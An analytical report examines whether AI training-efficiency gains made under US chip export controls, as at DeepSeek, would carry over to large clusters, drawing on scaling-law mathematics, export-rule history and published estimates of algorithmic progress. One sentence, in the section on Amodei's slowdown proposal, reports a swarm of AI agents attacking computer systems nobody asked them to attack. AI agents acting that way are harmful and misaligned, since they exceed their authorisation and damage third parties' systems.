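# Whether AI efficiency gains made under chip scarcity carry over to large clusters

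## How training efficiency is measured, and which chips were restricted

Training efficiency in AI means how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that do most of this computation. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have nonetheless trained strong models on fewer or weaker chips than their American rivals use, partly by using better methods. Researchers disagree about how much those methods would help the same developers if they had large numbers of advanced chips.

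Suppose a chip-poor lab, meaning one whose hardware is well below that of the largest developers, has 2,000 restricted chips and finds a way to halve its training cost. If it then receives 100,000 unrestricted chips, the same method might still halve the cost, cut it by much more than half, or not reduce it at all.

Whether an efficiency gain carries over to a large cluster depends partly on its source. A lab might halve its training time by needing half as many arithmetic operations to reach the same model quality, or by doing the same operations in half the time because its chips spend less time waiting for data. A run of $C$ operations on $N$ chips, each rated at $p$ operations per second and running at a fraction $u$ of that rate, takes $C/(Npu)$ seconds. Better training methods lower $C$, and better engineering raises $u$. Much of DeepSeek's engineering for the H800, a chip whose links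 to other chips were deliberately slowed, went into raising $u$. The standard measures of algorithmic progress count only reductions in $C$.

### Loss, scaling laws and the compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Loss is the model's prediction error, which for a language model means how badly it predicts the next piece of text in material held back from training. When researchers train one design at several sizes, the loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, and they call the curve they fit to those runs a scaling law. A common form is

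$$L(C) = E + aC^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, $a$ sets the height of the curve and $\alpha$, the scaling exponent, sets how fast loss falls. The exponents are small. With $\alpha = 0.06$, ten times the compute takes about 13% off the part of the loss that lies above the floor.

On a graph of loss above the floor against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, each scaling law is a straight line sloping down to the right. The line for a new method sits below the line for an older one, the reference algorithm. The horizontal distance between them at a given loss is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method needs to match the new one. If the lines are parallel, the gain is scale-invariant, a constant multiplier. If their slopes differ, the gain is scale-dependent. It grows with compute if the new line is steeper,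 and shrinks if the new line is shallower, until the lines eventually cross.

The algebra is short. Let the old method's loss above the floor be $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's $bC'^{-\beta}$, with the same floor for both. The new method matches an old-method run of size $C$ when

$$aC^{-\alpha} = bC'^{-\beta}, \quad\text{so}\quad C' = (b/a)^{1/\beta}\,C^{\alpha/\beta}$$

and dividing $C$ by $C'$ gives the gain:

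$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The power of $C$ vanishes only when $\alpha = \beta$. Any difference between the exponents, however slight, makes the gain depend on scale.

If $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\beta = 0.09$, the gain grows in proportion to $C^{1/3}$. A gain of 6 in a very small run of $10^{15}$ FLOP would then become about 2,800 at $10^{23}$ FLOP, because multiplying compute by $10^8$ multiplies the gain by $10^{8/3}$, or about 464. These exponents are illustrative, but experiments have shown the same pattern. In one comparison of a modern transformer (the network design behind most current language models) with an older design, the LSTM, the gain rose from 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP to 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI.

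Extrapolations like this are fragile. If the true $\beta$ in the example were 0.08 rather than 0.09, the gain at $10^{23}$ FLOP would be 600 rather than 2,800, and an error of 0.01 in an exponent is easy to make when all the runs are small. The gain also depends on which method's compute is on the horizontal axis. The figure of 2,800 is the saving from using the new method to match an old-method run of $10^{23}$ FLOP. A lab that spends $10^{23}$ FLOP on the new method is much further down the steeper line, and the same pair of lines implies that matching its result with the old method would take about 147,000 times as much compute.

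The second way of reading the graph is the one that fits a lab with a new cluster, and it leads to the idea of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods in use. It is the amount of compute the lab would have needed with the reference algorithm. In terms of the compute the lab really spends, the gain is

$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C'^{\,\beta/\alpha-1}$$

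and effective compute therefore grows as $C'^{\,\beta/\alpha}$.

In the opening case, going from 2,000 chips to 100,000 multiplies compute by 50, if the chips are equally fast and busy and the run lasts as long. The halving counts as a gain of 2 at 2,000 chips.

- With equal exponents the gain is still 2, and effective compute rises 50-fold along with the hardware.
- With $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\beta = 0.09$ the gain grows to about 14, and effective compute rises about 350-fold.
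- With the exponents swapped, the saving has disappeared by the time compute has grown eightfold. At 50 times the compute the new method costs nearly twice as much as the old one, and the lab would do better to go back.

All three labs would have reported the same result on their 2,000 chips.

### Measuring the gain in practice

The cleanest way to find out which case applies is to train both methods at several budgets and compare the fitted curves. This is expensive, so experimenters mostly do small runs and extrapolate. The losses are comparable only if both methods are tested on the same text, and the formula above no longer holds if the methods have different loss floors.

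Most published estimates come from observation instead. Researchers record when existing models came out, how much compute went into each and how well each scores on some test. Some then pick a score and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls from year to year. Others fit a statistical model that relates compute, ability and date. Epoch AI surveyed such estimates for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and found that they ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times less compute per year for the same ability. The survey author's best guess is about 10 times per year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and the author expects that guess to change.

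The range is wide because developers often keep their training compute secret, and models reach the top scores on tests too soon for the tests to track a long trend. A fit to only a few models can give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Other comparisons give smaller, more plausible gains. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the company's GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times per year. But MMLU scores also improve with better training data, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

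Two of the weaknesses are directly relevant to labs with few chips. First, the statistical models usually assume that all labs have equally good methods at a given date. The Epoch AI survey calls this assumption clearly false, although its author made it in an earlier paper, and cites a criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Second, the largest training runs grew throughout the years these datasets cover, and an annual average cannot distinguish a year in which researchers found new methods from one in which developers ran an old, scale-dependent method on bigger clusters, a difference that matters greatly to a lab whose cluster did not grow.

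### Why a large run needs fast links

No single chip can train a large model in a useful time, so developers divide the work. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the training text, and computes a correction to each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The chips must then average their corrections before starting the next step, and a large run has many steps. For a model of 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, the corrections come to 20 gigabytes, and under the usual averaging procedure each chip sends about 40 gigabytes per step. Nvidia's H100 can send roughly 450 gigabytes per second to other chips in the same server, and its export version, the H800, roughly 200, so sending the corrections takes about 0.09 seconds on the H100 and 0.2 on the H800. If the arithmetic takes another 0.2 seconds and doesn't overlap with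 the sending, each step takes 0.29 seconds on the H100 and 0.4 on the H800, which is idle for half of that time.

Larger models and larger clusters both add to the traffic. A model too big for one chip's memory has to be spread over several, which then exchange intermediate results within every layer of the network. If the amount of text per step stays fixed, adding chips leaves each one with less arithmetic but no fewer corrections to exchange, and more of the traffic has to leave the server for a slower network. Engineers hide much of the delay by sending data while the arithmetic continues, but this works only if the arithmetic lasts long enough. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of the attached memory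 took more than three years to double. Their memory figures concern traffic between a chip and its own memory rather than between chips, but in both cases arithmetic has sped up more quickly than data movement.

### The export rules and the chips they produced

The first US controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, could therefore avoid the controls by reducing only one of them. It kept the arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100, slowed the links, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 (from late 2022) and the H800 (from 2023). On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the bandwidth threshold and based the test on arithmetic speed, so the controls then covered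 both chips. Nvidia responded by reducing arithmetic speed instead. Its H20 has full-speed links but about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | Links within a server, gigabytes per second, both directions | Place in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | export version; restricted from October 2023 |
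| H100 | 989 | 900 | restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | export version; restricted from October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | export version; halted in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | full specification; case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

"Restricted chip" covers two different handicaps. A lab with H800s has plenty of arithmetic capacity but struggles to keep it busy because the links between chips are slow. A lab with H20s has good links but little arithmetic capacity. If it moved from 2,000 H20s to 100,000 H200s, its rated arithmetic capacity would rise more than 300-fold. A lab that started with 2,000 H800s would see a 50-fold rise and also get much faster links.

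The Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers of the H200, which is not a cut-down chip. The administration formally eased the restrictions in January 2026 and imposed a 25% tariff on eligible chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change in policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a reduction by a factor of about 6.7, the same as the ratio between the H200 and the H20 in the table.

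Deliveries of H200s to China lagged well behind US approvals. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also holding chips back. When the first deliveries came in August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) put the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each,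 and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne. The jump to 100,000 unrestricted chips is therefore close to what the US licences allowed each company on paper, and about ten times what those companies had received.

Chinese firms could also rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with a rule that, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), should stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Since 19 November, anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides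 "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor never enforced.

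As of the start of December 2026, US rules still let Chinese companies apply for H200s, with applications reviewed case by case, and require a licence for large-scale remote access. In practice, the legal supply has stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, but said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. Congress may tighten the rules again. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the annual defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The main bill would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

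## The view that efficiency gains multiply whatever hardware arrives

People on both sides of the argument over these export rules treat the gain from a better training method as a constant multiplier. They assume that a method that halves the cost of training on 2,000 chips will also halve it on 100,000, so every chip the lab adds will do the work of two. They draw opposite conclusions from this about selling chips to China.

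### Compute multipliers

The best-known statement of this idea is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic. He calls an improvement that lowers the cost of reaching a given ability a "compute multiplier", and writes that every leading company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes ones of about 2x, and occasionally ones of about 10x. With a 2x multiplier, a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and one that solves 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million. The multiplier halves the cost in both cases, even though the second budget is ten times the first.

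Five efficiency gains of 1.2x and one of 2x multiply to almost 5x. Amodei guessed that the whole field was gaining about 4x a year, up from the 1.68x his team had estimated in 2020. Multiplying gains assumes that they don't overlap, but sometimes they do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a set of changes to the transformer whose separate gains multiply to 3.5x but which gave only 1.3x together.

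Amodei expects companies to respond to cheaper training by building stronger models for the same money or more, rather than by buying fewer chips, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. He therefore expected both American and Chinese labs to use whatever was new in DeepSeek's methods in training runs costing billions of dollars. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million on the run that produced DeepSeek-V3, so he was assuming that the gains would hold at budgets at least several hundred times larger.

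The same reasoning led Amodei to call V3 an ordinary result. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, and at 4x a year an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, by a factor that Amodei estimated at two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. He judged V3 to be on that trend at best. His calculation multiplies the savings from a year's progress by the savings from lower quality, which is valid only if the efficiency gain is about the same at every point on the curve.

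Amodei made a partial exception for reinforcement learning, the second training stage, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. In early 2025 every developer was spending so little on this stage that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could produce good reasoning models at the same time. He expected this situation to end quickly as budgets grew.

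He gave no measurements of any method at two scales, and he called the scaling-curve analysis a crude average. His definition is also broader than the compute-equivalent gain, because it includes more efficient ways of running a model on the hardware and even new generations of chips. A technique that keeps an H800 busy despite its slow links would count as a multiplier, but it could help little on a chip with fast links, even if the scaling laws are parallel.

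### A halving every eight months

Most of the statistical support comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of test text, and were able to use 231 models for which they knew the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. To these they fitted a scaling law in which both inputs become more productive each year:

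$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha_D}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y-Y_0)}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y-Y_0)}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training data, $Y$ the year and $Y_0$ a reference year. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so effective compute is

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C\, e^{(g_N+g_D)(Y-Y_0)}$$

The multiplier depends only on the year, so a student's small model and the largest model of the same year get the same one. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains are constant across scale when they wrote the equation, rather than finding this in the data. They then estimated how fast the multiplier grew over time.

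Their preferred fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Hardware and spending account for somewhat more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

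The 22,000 figure is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over nine years, doubling every 14.3 months gives a factor of about 190, while doubling every 4.5 months gives about 17 million. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, carries the trend further and gives a 262,000-fold reduction over 12 years, which equals eighteen halvings of eight months each. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

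They warn that some improvements probably stop helping as models grow, that recent ones might do little or nothing for a small model, and that older designs such as the LSTM can beat the transformer when compute is scarce. They also say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make a very small model match a very large one. Versions of their equation in which the exponents change over time predicted held-out results almost as well as their preferred version (an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91, against about 0.91). Their data are therefore compatible with constant multipliers but cannot rule out multipliers that vary with scale.

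Ho and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over earlier designs at 6.6x for a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOP and 7.2x for $10^{25}$. Their model nearly guaranteed that these figures would be similar, because it assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage at every scale and left the exponents unchanged. When researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM side by side, the advantage quadrupled over a thirtyfold increase in compute. According to Forethought, the same experiments led to a projected total gain of 21,400-fold, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, but only 155-fold with compute held fixed.

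### Labs with better methods than their rivals

A multiplier that depends only on the year must also be the same for every lab. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines how estimates of progress are biased when methods differ between labs. Suppose the labs with the most data also have the best methods. Their models have a lower loss for both reasons, but the statistical fit accounts only for the data, so it overestimates the effect of data and underestimates the rate of progress over time. If labs with better methods instead use less data because they need less, the estimated rate is too high.

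Whitfill does not know which case is real. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. Whitfill warns against taking these exact figures seriously. One piece of evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by that exponent, so the published rate could be nine times the true one. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass. If it applied to the whole trend, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold, because dividing a growth rate by nine means taking the ninth root of the total.

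DeepSeek, with good methods and modest hardware, is the second kind of lab. If chip scarcity generally makes labs more efficient, there is reason to suspect that the published rates are too high, at least when they come from data in which such labs are common.

Later estimates, which rely on more recent models, are mostly higher. Epoch AI's survey lists 3x a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025); 6x, 10x and 20x from a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, depending on the method; and a median of 16x from Scher (2025), whose overall judgement is 20x. Several include some gains from post-training. Like the older estimates, almost none can separate a gain that is the same at every level of compute from one that grows with compute. The difference between 3x and 20x matters a good deal to forecasters, but neither figure is evidence that the gain is the same at every level of compute.

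### Opposite policies from one premise

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, published by the Brookings Institution on January 29, 2025, argues that the controls are backfiring. It says that engineers who cannot buy more computing power have to use what they have more efficiently, while American engineers are under less pressure to do so. It also predicts that China will "inevitably" make its own leading-edge chips and will then have both the capacity and the efficient algorithms. This argument assumes that the efficiency gains carry over to larger clusters. If DeepSeek's methods worked only on clusters of the size it had in 2024, China would gain the new chips' computing power but not the added efficiency.

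Amodei and RAND start from the same premise and want stricter controls. If a better method doubles the work each chip can do, each chip that China fails to obtain deprives it of twice as much work. RAND adds that companies such as OpenAI and Google, with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, can use DeepSeek's discoveries to train stronger models than DeepSeek can. Both reject a third argument, that efficient models show large numbers of advanced chips to be unnecessary. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that this argument was gaining ground at the time.

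One premise can support both policies. For example, a rich lab might have 50 times the hardware of a chip-poor lab, while the chip-poor lab's methods are five times as efficient. Each lab's effective compute, measured in units of the chip-poor lab's hardware, depends on what happens next.

| | Rich lab | Chip-poor lab |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 5 |
| The rich lab learns the methods | 250 | 5 |
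| The chip-poor lab gets equal hardware first | 50 | 250 |
| Both happen | 250 | 250 |

RAND and Amodei have the second row in mind, and Brookings fears something like the third or fourth. The third row is unlikely for DeepSeek's methods, because DeepSeek described them in a public paper that rivals could read. The fourth row is still much better for the chip-poor lab than the first. The two camps therefore differ on how soon China will get the hardware and whether scarcity produces methods that rich labs would not have found themselves.

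On the second question, RAND answers that American companies also optimise within fixed budgets, and that a chip shortage limits the experiments through which labs discover better methods. Gregory Allen similarly testified to the House science committee that DeepSeek's reported $5.576 million paid for the final training run and none of the hundreds of experiments before it. RAND also argues that if less compute led to better innovation, startups with little of it would be leading the field. This argument is weaker, because startups lack much else besides chips. Still, DeepSeek is a poor example of invention under scarcity. It had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on high-end chips its main constraint.

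Pilz, Heim and Brown set out the general argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), before DeepSeek became famous. They describe two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). The cost of training one kind of image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, so almost anyone could afford one, but by then the largest spenders could afford something much better. If everyone has the same methods, the largest spenders reach each new ability first and the others follow.

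This conclusion requires only that the new method be better at every budget and that more compute keep producing better models. The gain need not be a constant multiplier. A gain that grows with scale would strengthen the conclusion, while one that shrinks would let smaller labs catch up. A ceiling on useful performance would also let them catch up. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains hardly matter. When Pilz and colleagues drop the assumption of equal access, they discuss large companies that keep their best methods secret, but not a smaller lab with better methods than the leaders, which is the case Brookings cares about.

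Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, makes a stronger argument for controls. It describes better algorithms as "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", and adds that they also depend partly on compute, because labs with more chips can run more of the experiments that lead to improvements. It cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, and says that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible. These two figures are consistent if efficiency gains multiply compute by the same factor at any scale, since an 11-fold advantage would then equal about 21 months of better methods at 4x a year, or 12 months at 10x. It also cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which would mean that Brookings' combination of capacity and efficiency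 is a long way off.

By September the lead over China also mattered to a proposal for slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on developers to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up, because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and as much coordination with other governments as possible. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, as Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*. He therefore asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to act against smuggling and remote access, as quoted by Stan (2026)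 in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. If Chinese labs could make up for missing chips with better methods, withholding chips would give democracies little extra time.

Bauschard objects that Amodei never says which abilities the lead should be in, or how a lead in models becomes military dominance. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, and this competition is a reason for caution about the January 2025 essay as well. Amodei has seen results from large training runs that outsiders have not, but he has not published any that compare the gain from one method at two scales.

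The premise appears in China too. *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* ("Can large models run without Nvidia?", 2026), an analysis for investors on the Chinese business site Huxiu, estimates the cost of producing a token as the price of the chip divided by the product of chip performance, software utilisation and model efficiency. A token is a small piece of text that a model produces. The formula concerns running models rather than training them, but it has the same structure, since doubling any one of the three factors in the product halves the cost whatever the other two are.

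### What a lab with new hardware should find

If a lab measured a gain of 2 over a reference algorithm on 2,000 chips and now has 100,000, then under the multiplier view its methods will still give a gain of 2, and its effective compute will rise 50-fold with the hardware. With a scaling exponent of 0.06, that rise cuts the part of the loss above the floor by 21%. If better methods raise effective compute 3x a year, the new hardware is equivalent to about three and a half years of progress in methods. At 20x a year, it is equivalent to about 16 months.

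The view would be wrong for those methods if the gain at the larger budget turned out to be 14, or if it had vanished. Small runs cannot settle this in advance because they leave the exponents too uncertain. A fair test also has to be based on the operations the lab actually performs, since idle new chips would make the results disappointing for reasons unrelated to the methods.

This view also implies that a lab whose methods are secret and five times as efficient as its competitors' should have five times their effective compute once it has equal hardware. At a growth rate of 4x a year, that is a lead of about 14 months. If the competitors already have the methods, the lab should match them but not pull ahead.

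DeepSeek may provide a test of this view. It is installing 160,000 Chinese-made chips in a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and they are due to come into service between late 2027 and early 2028, according to Huxiu. DeepSeek would also have to train models there with an older method, because a scaling law fitted only to its own models cannot show whether they keep the same proportional advantage over older ones as compute grows.

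## The view that most measured gains appear only at large training scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) compared an old method with a new one by training models of several sizes, all far smaller than DeepSeek's. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they conclude that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from two changes whose value grows with training compute. If they are right, a lab limited to small training runs in those years got little of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

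### Small gains that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, built from standard modern components. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, retuned the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a poor result, about what a model would get by choosing among 200 equally likely tokens at every step, but it was the lowest loss that all the altered models could reach.

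| Modern component | Alternative | Gain from the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside the network) before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a rule for updating the parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17x |
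| RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation formula | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
| Cosine schedule for lowering the learning rate | Earlier schedules | under 1.05x |

None of these reaches 2x, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss, but multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the LSTM to an early transformer, predicts 21.7 times less. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping parts one at a time overstates each part's contribution.

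The size of the overlap depends on how one measures it. Forethought quotes a combined gain of 1.3x for the four changes that separate an early transformer from a modern one, a figure that comes from comparing fitted scaling laws. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7x, much closer to the 3.5x predicted from the separate gains. For the modern transformer against the LSTM, individual runs give 5.9x, which is further from the prediction from the separate gains.

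Three other kinds of improvement were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough estimates from other people's work of 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76x. The 22,000x gain they had set out to explain is about 290 times larger than what they could account for in small models.

### A steeper line for the transformer

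To look for the missing factor, the researchers trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a much older Nvidia chip than the H100. They then fitted a scaling law to each design, using a loss floor of 1.9 for all.

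| Design | Scaling exponent | Coefficient ($a$) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM's line is clearly shallower than the other two. The modern transformer's advantage over it grew from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a lower loss. (The first version of the paper had slightly lower figures, including the 6.3 and 26 that Epoch AI quotes.) The 29x is partly an extrapolation, because by the fitted lines an LSTM would need close to $10^{18}$ FLOP to reach the lower loss, about ten times as much as the largest LSTM runs used. Within the range of the runs, the fitted advantage roughly doubles.

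The scaling lines for the two transformers are nearly parallel, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the later refinements as scale-invariant. But if the 0.004 gap between their exponents is real, the gain from those refinements would roughly double between $10^{15}$ FLOP and the compute budgets of 2023.

### How to split a budget between model size and text

The other scale-dependent change corrects a rule of thumb. With a given amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan, and including Amodei, advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind repeated the analysis in 2022 and found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. It demonstrated this with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. According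 to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the two used the same compute, but Gopher was trained on only a quarter as much text.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction and did not test it by training models. They took DeepMind's fitted formula for the loss as correct:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters ($N$), and the last term is the loss from having too little text ($D$, in tokens). Under Kaplan's rule $N$ grows as $C^{0.73}$ and $D$ as $C^{0.27}$. At $10^{19}$ FLOP that rule and the best split choose models of similar size, and switching gains almost nothing. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, they are far apart:

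| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from text | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Best split under the formula | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The model built by Kaplan's rule is short of text, and matching its loss with the better split takes 3.7 times less compute.

The shortage gets worse as budgets grow. With $D$ growing as $C^{0.27}$, the text term falls only as $C^{-0.27 \times 0.28}$, or about $C^{-0.076}$, and at large budgets it makes up nearly all of the loss above the floor. With the best split, both terms fall as $C^{-0.154}$. Using these two rates in the earlier formula, where the compute-equivalent gain grows as $C^{1-\alpha/\beta}$, gives an exponent of about 0.51, so at very large budgets the gain grows roughly with the square root of compute. In the full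 calculation, the gain is about 1.2x at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 18x at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

Once DeepMind had published the correction, labs could adopt it at no extra expense. A lab with a small cluster could follow the better rule immediately, but it would gain very little until it had a larger cluster.

### The total for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and multiplied three gains:

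- 352x from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer that follows Kaplan's rule
- 3.7x from moving to Chinchilla's rule
- 2.6x from the changes they treat as scale-invariant

The total gain is about 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it, and the move from LSTM to transformer alone makes up 72%.

The fitted values in the table of exponents allow a check. Putting the LSTM and the early transformer into the formula for effective compute gives

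$$\left(\frac{39.7}{74.9}\right)^{1/0.067} \left(1.3 \times 10^{22}\right)^{0.089/0.067 - 1} \approx 1{,}400$$

which is close to the 1,309x that Gundlach and colleagues report for the two scale-dependent changes together. Rounded exponents can account for the difference. The experiments used a split between text and parameters close to Chinchilla's, so the 1,309x already includes the correction, and an error in the 3.7 would change only how much of the credit goes to each change.

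The factor of 352 is far larger than the 6.6x that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer at almost the same budget. They acknowledged that their figure could be too low if the transformer also made larger amounts of compute usable.

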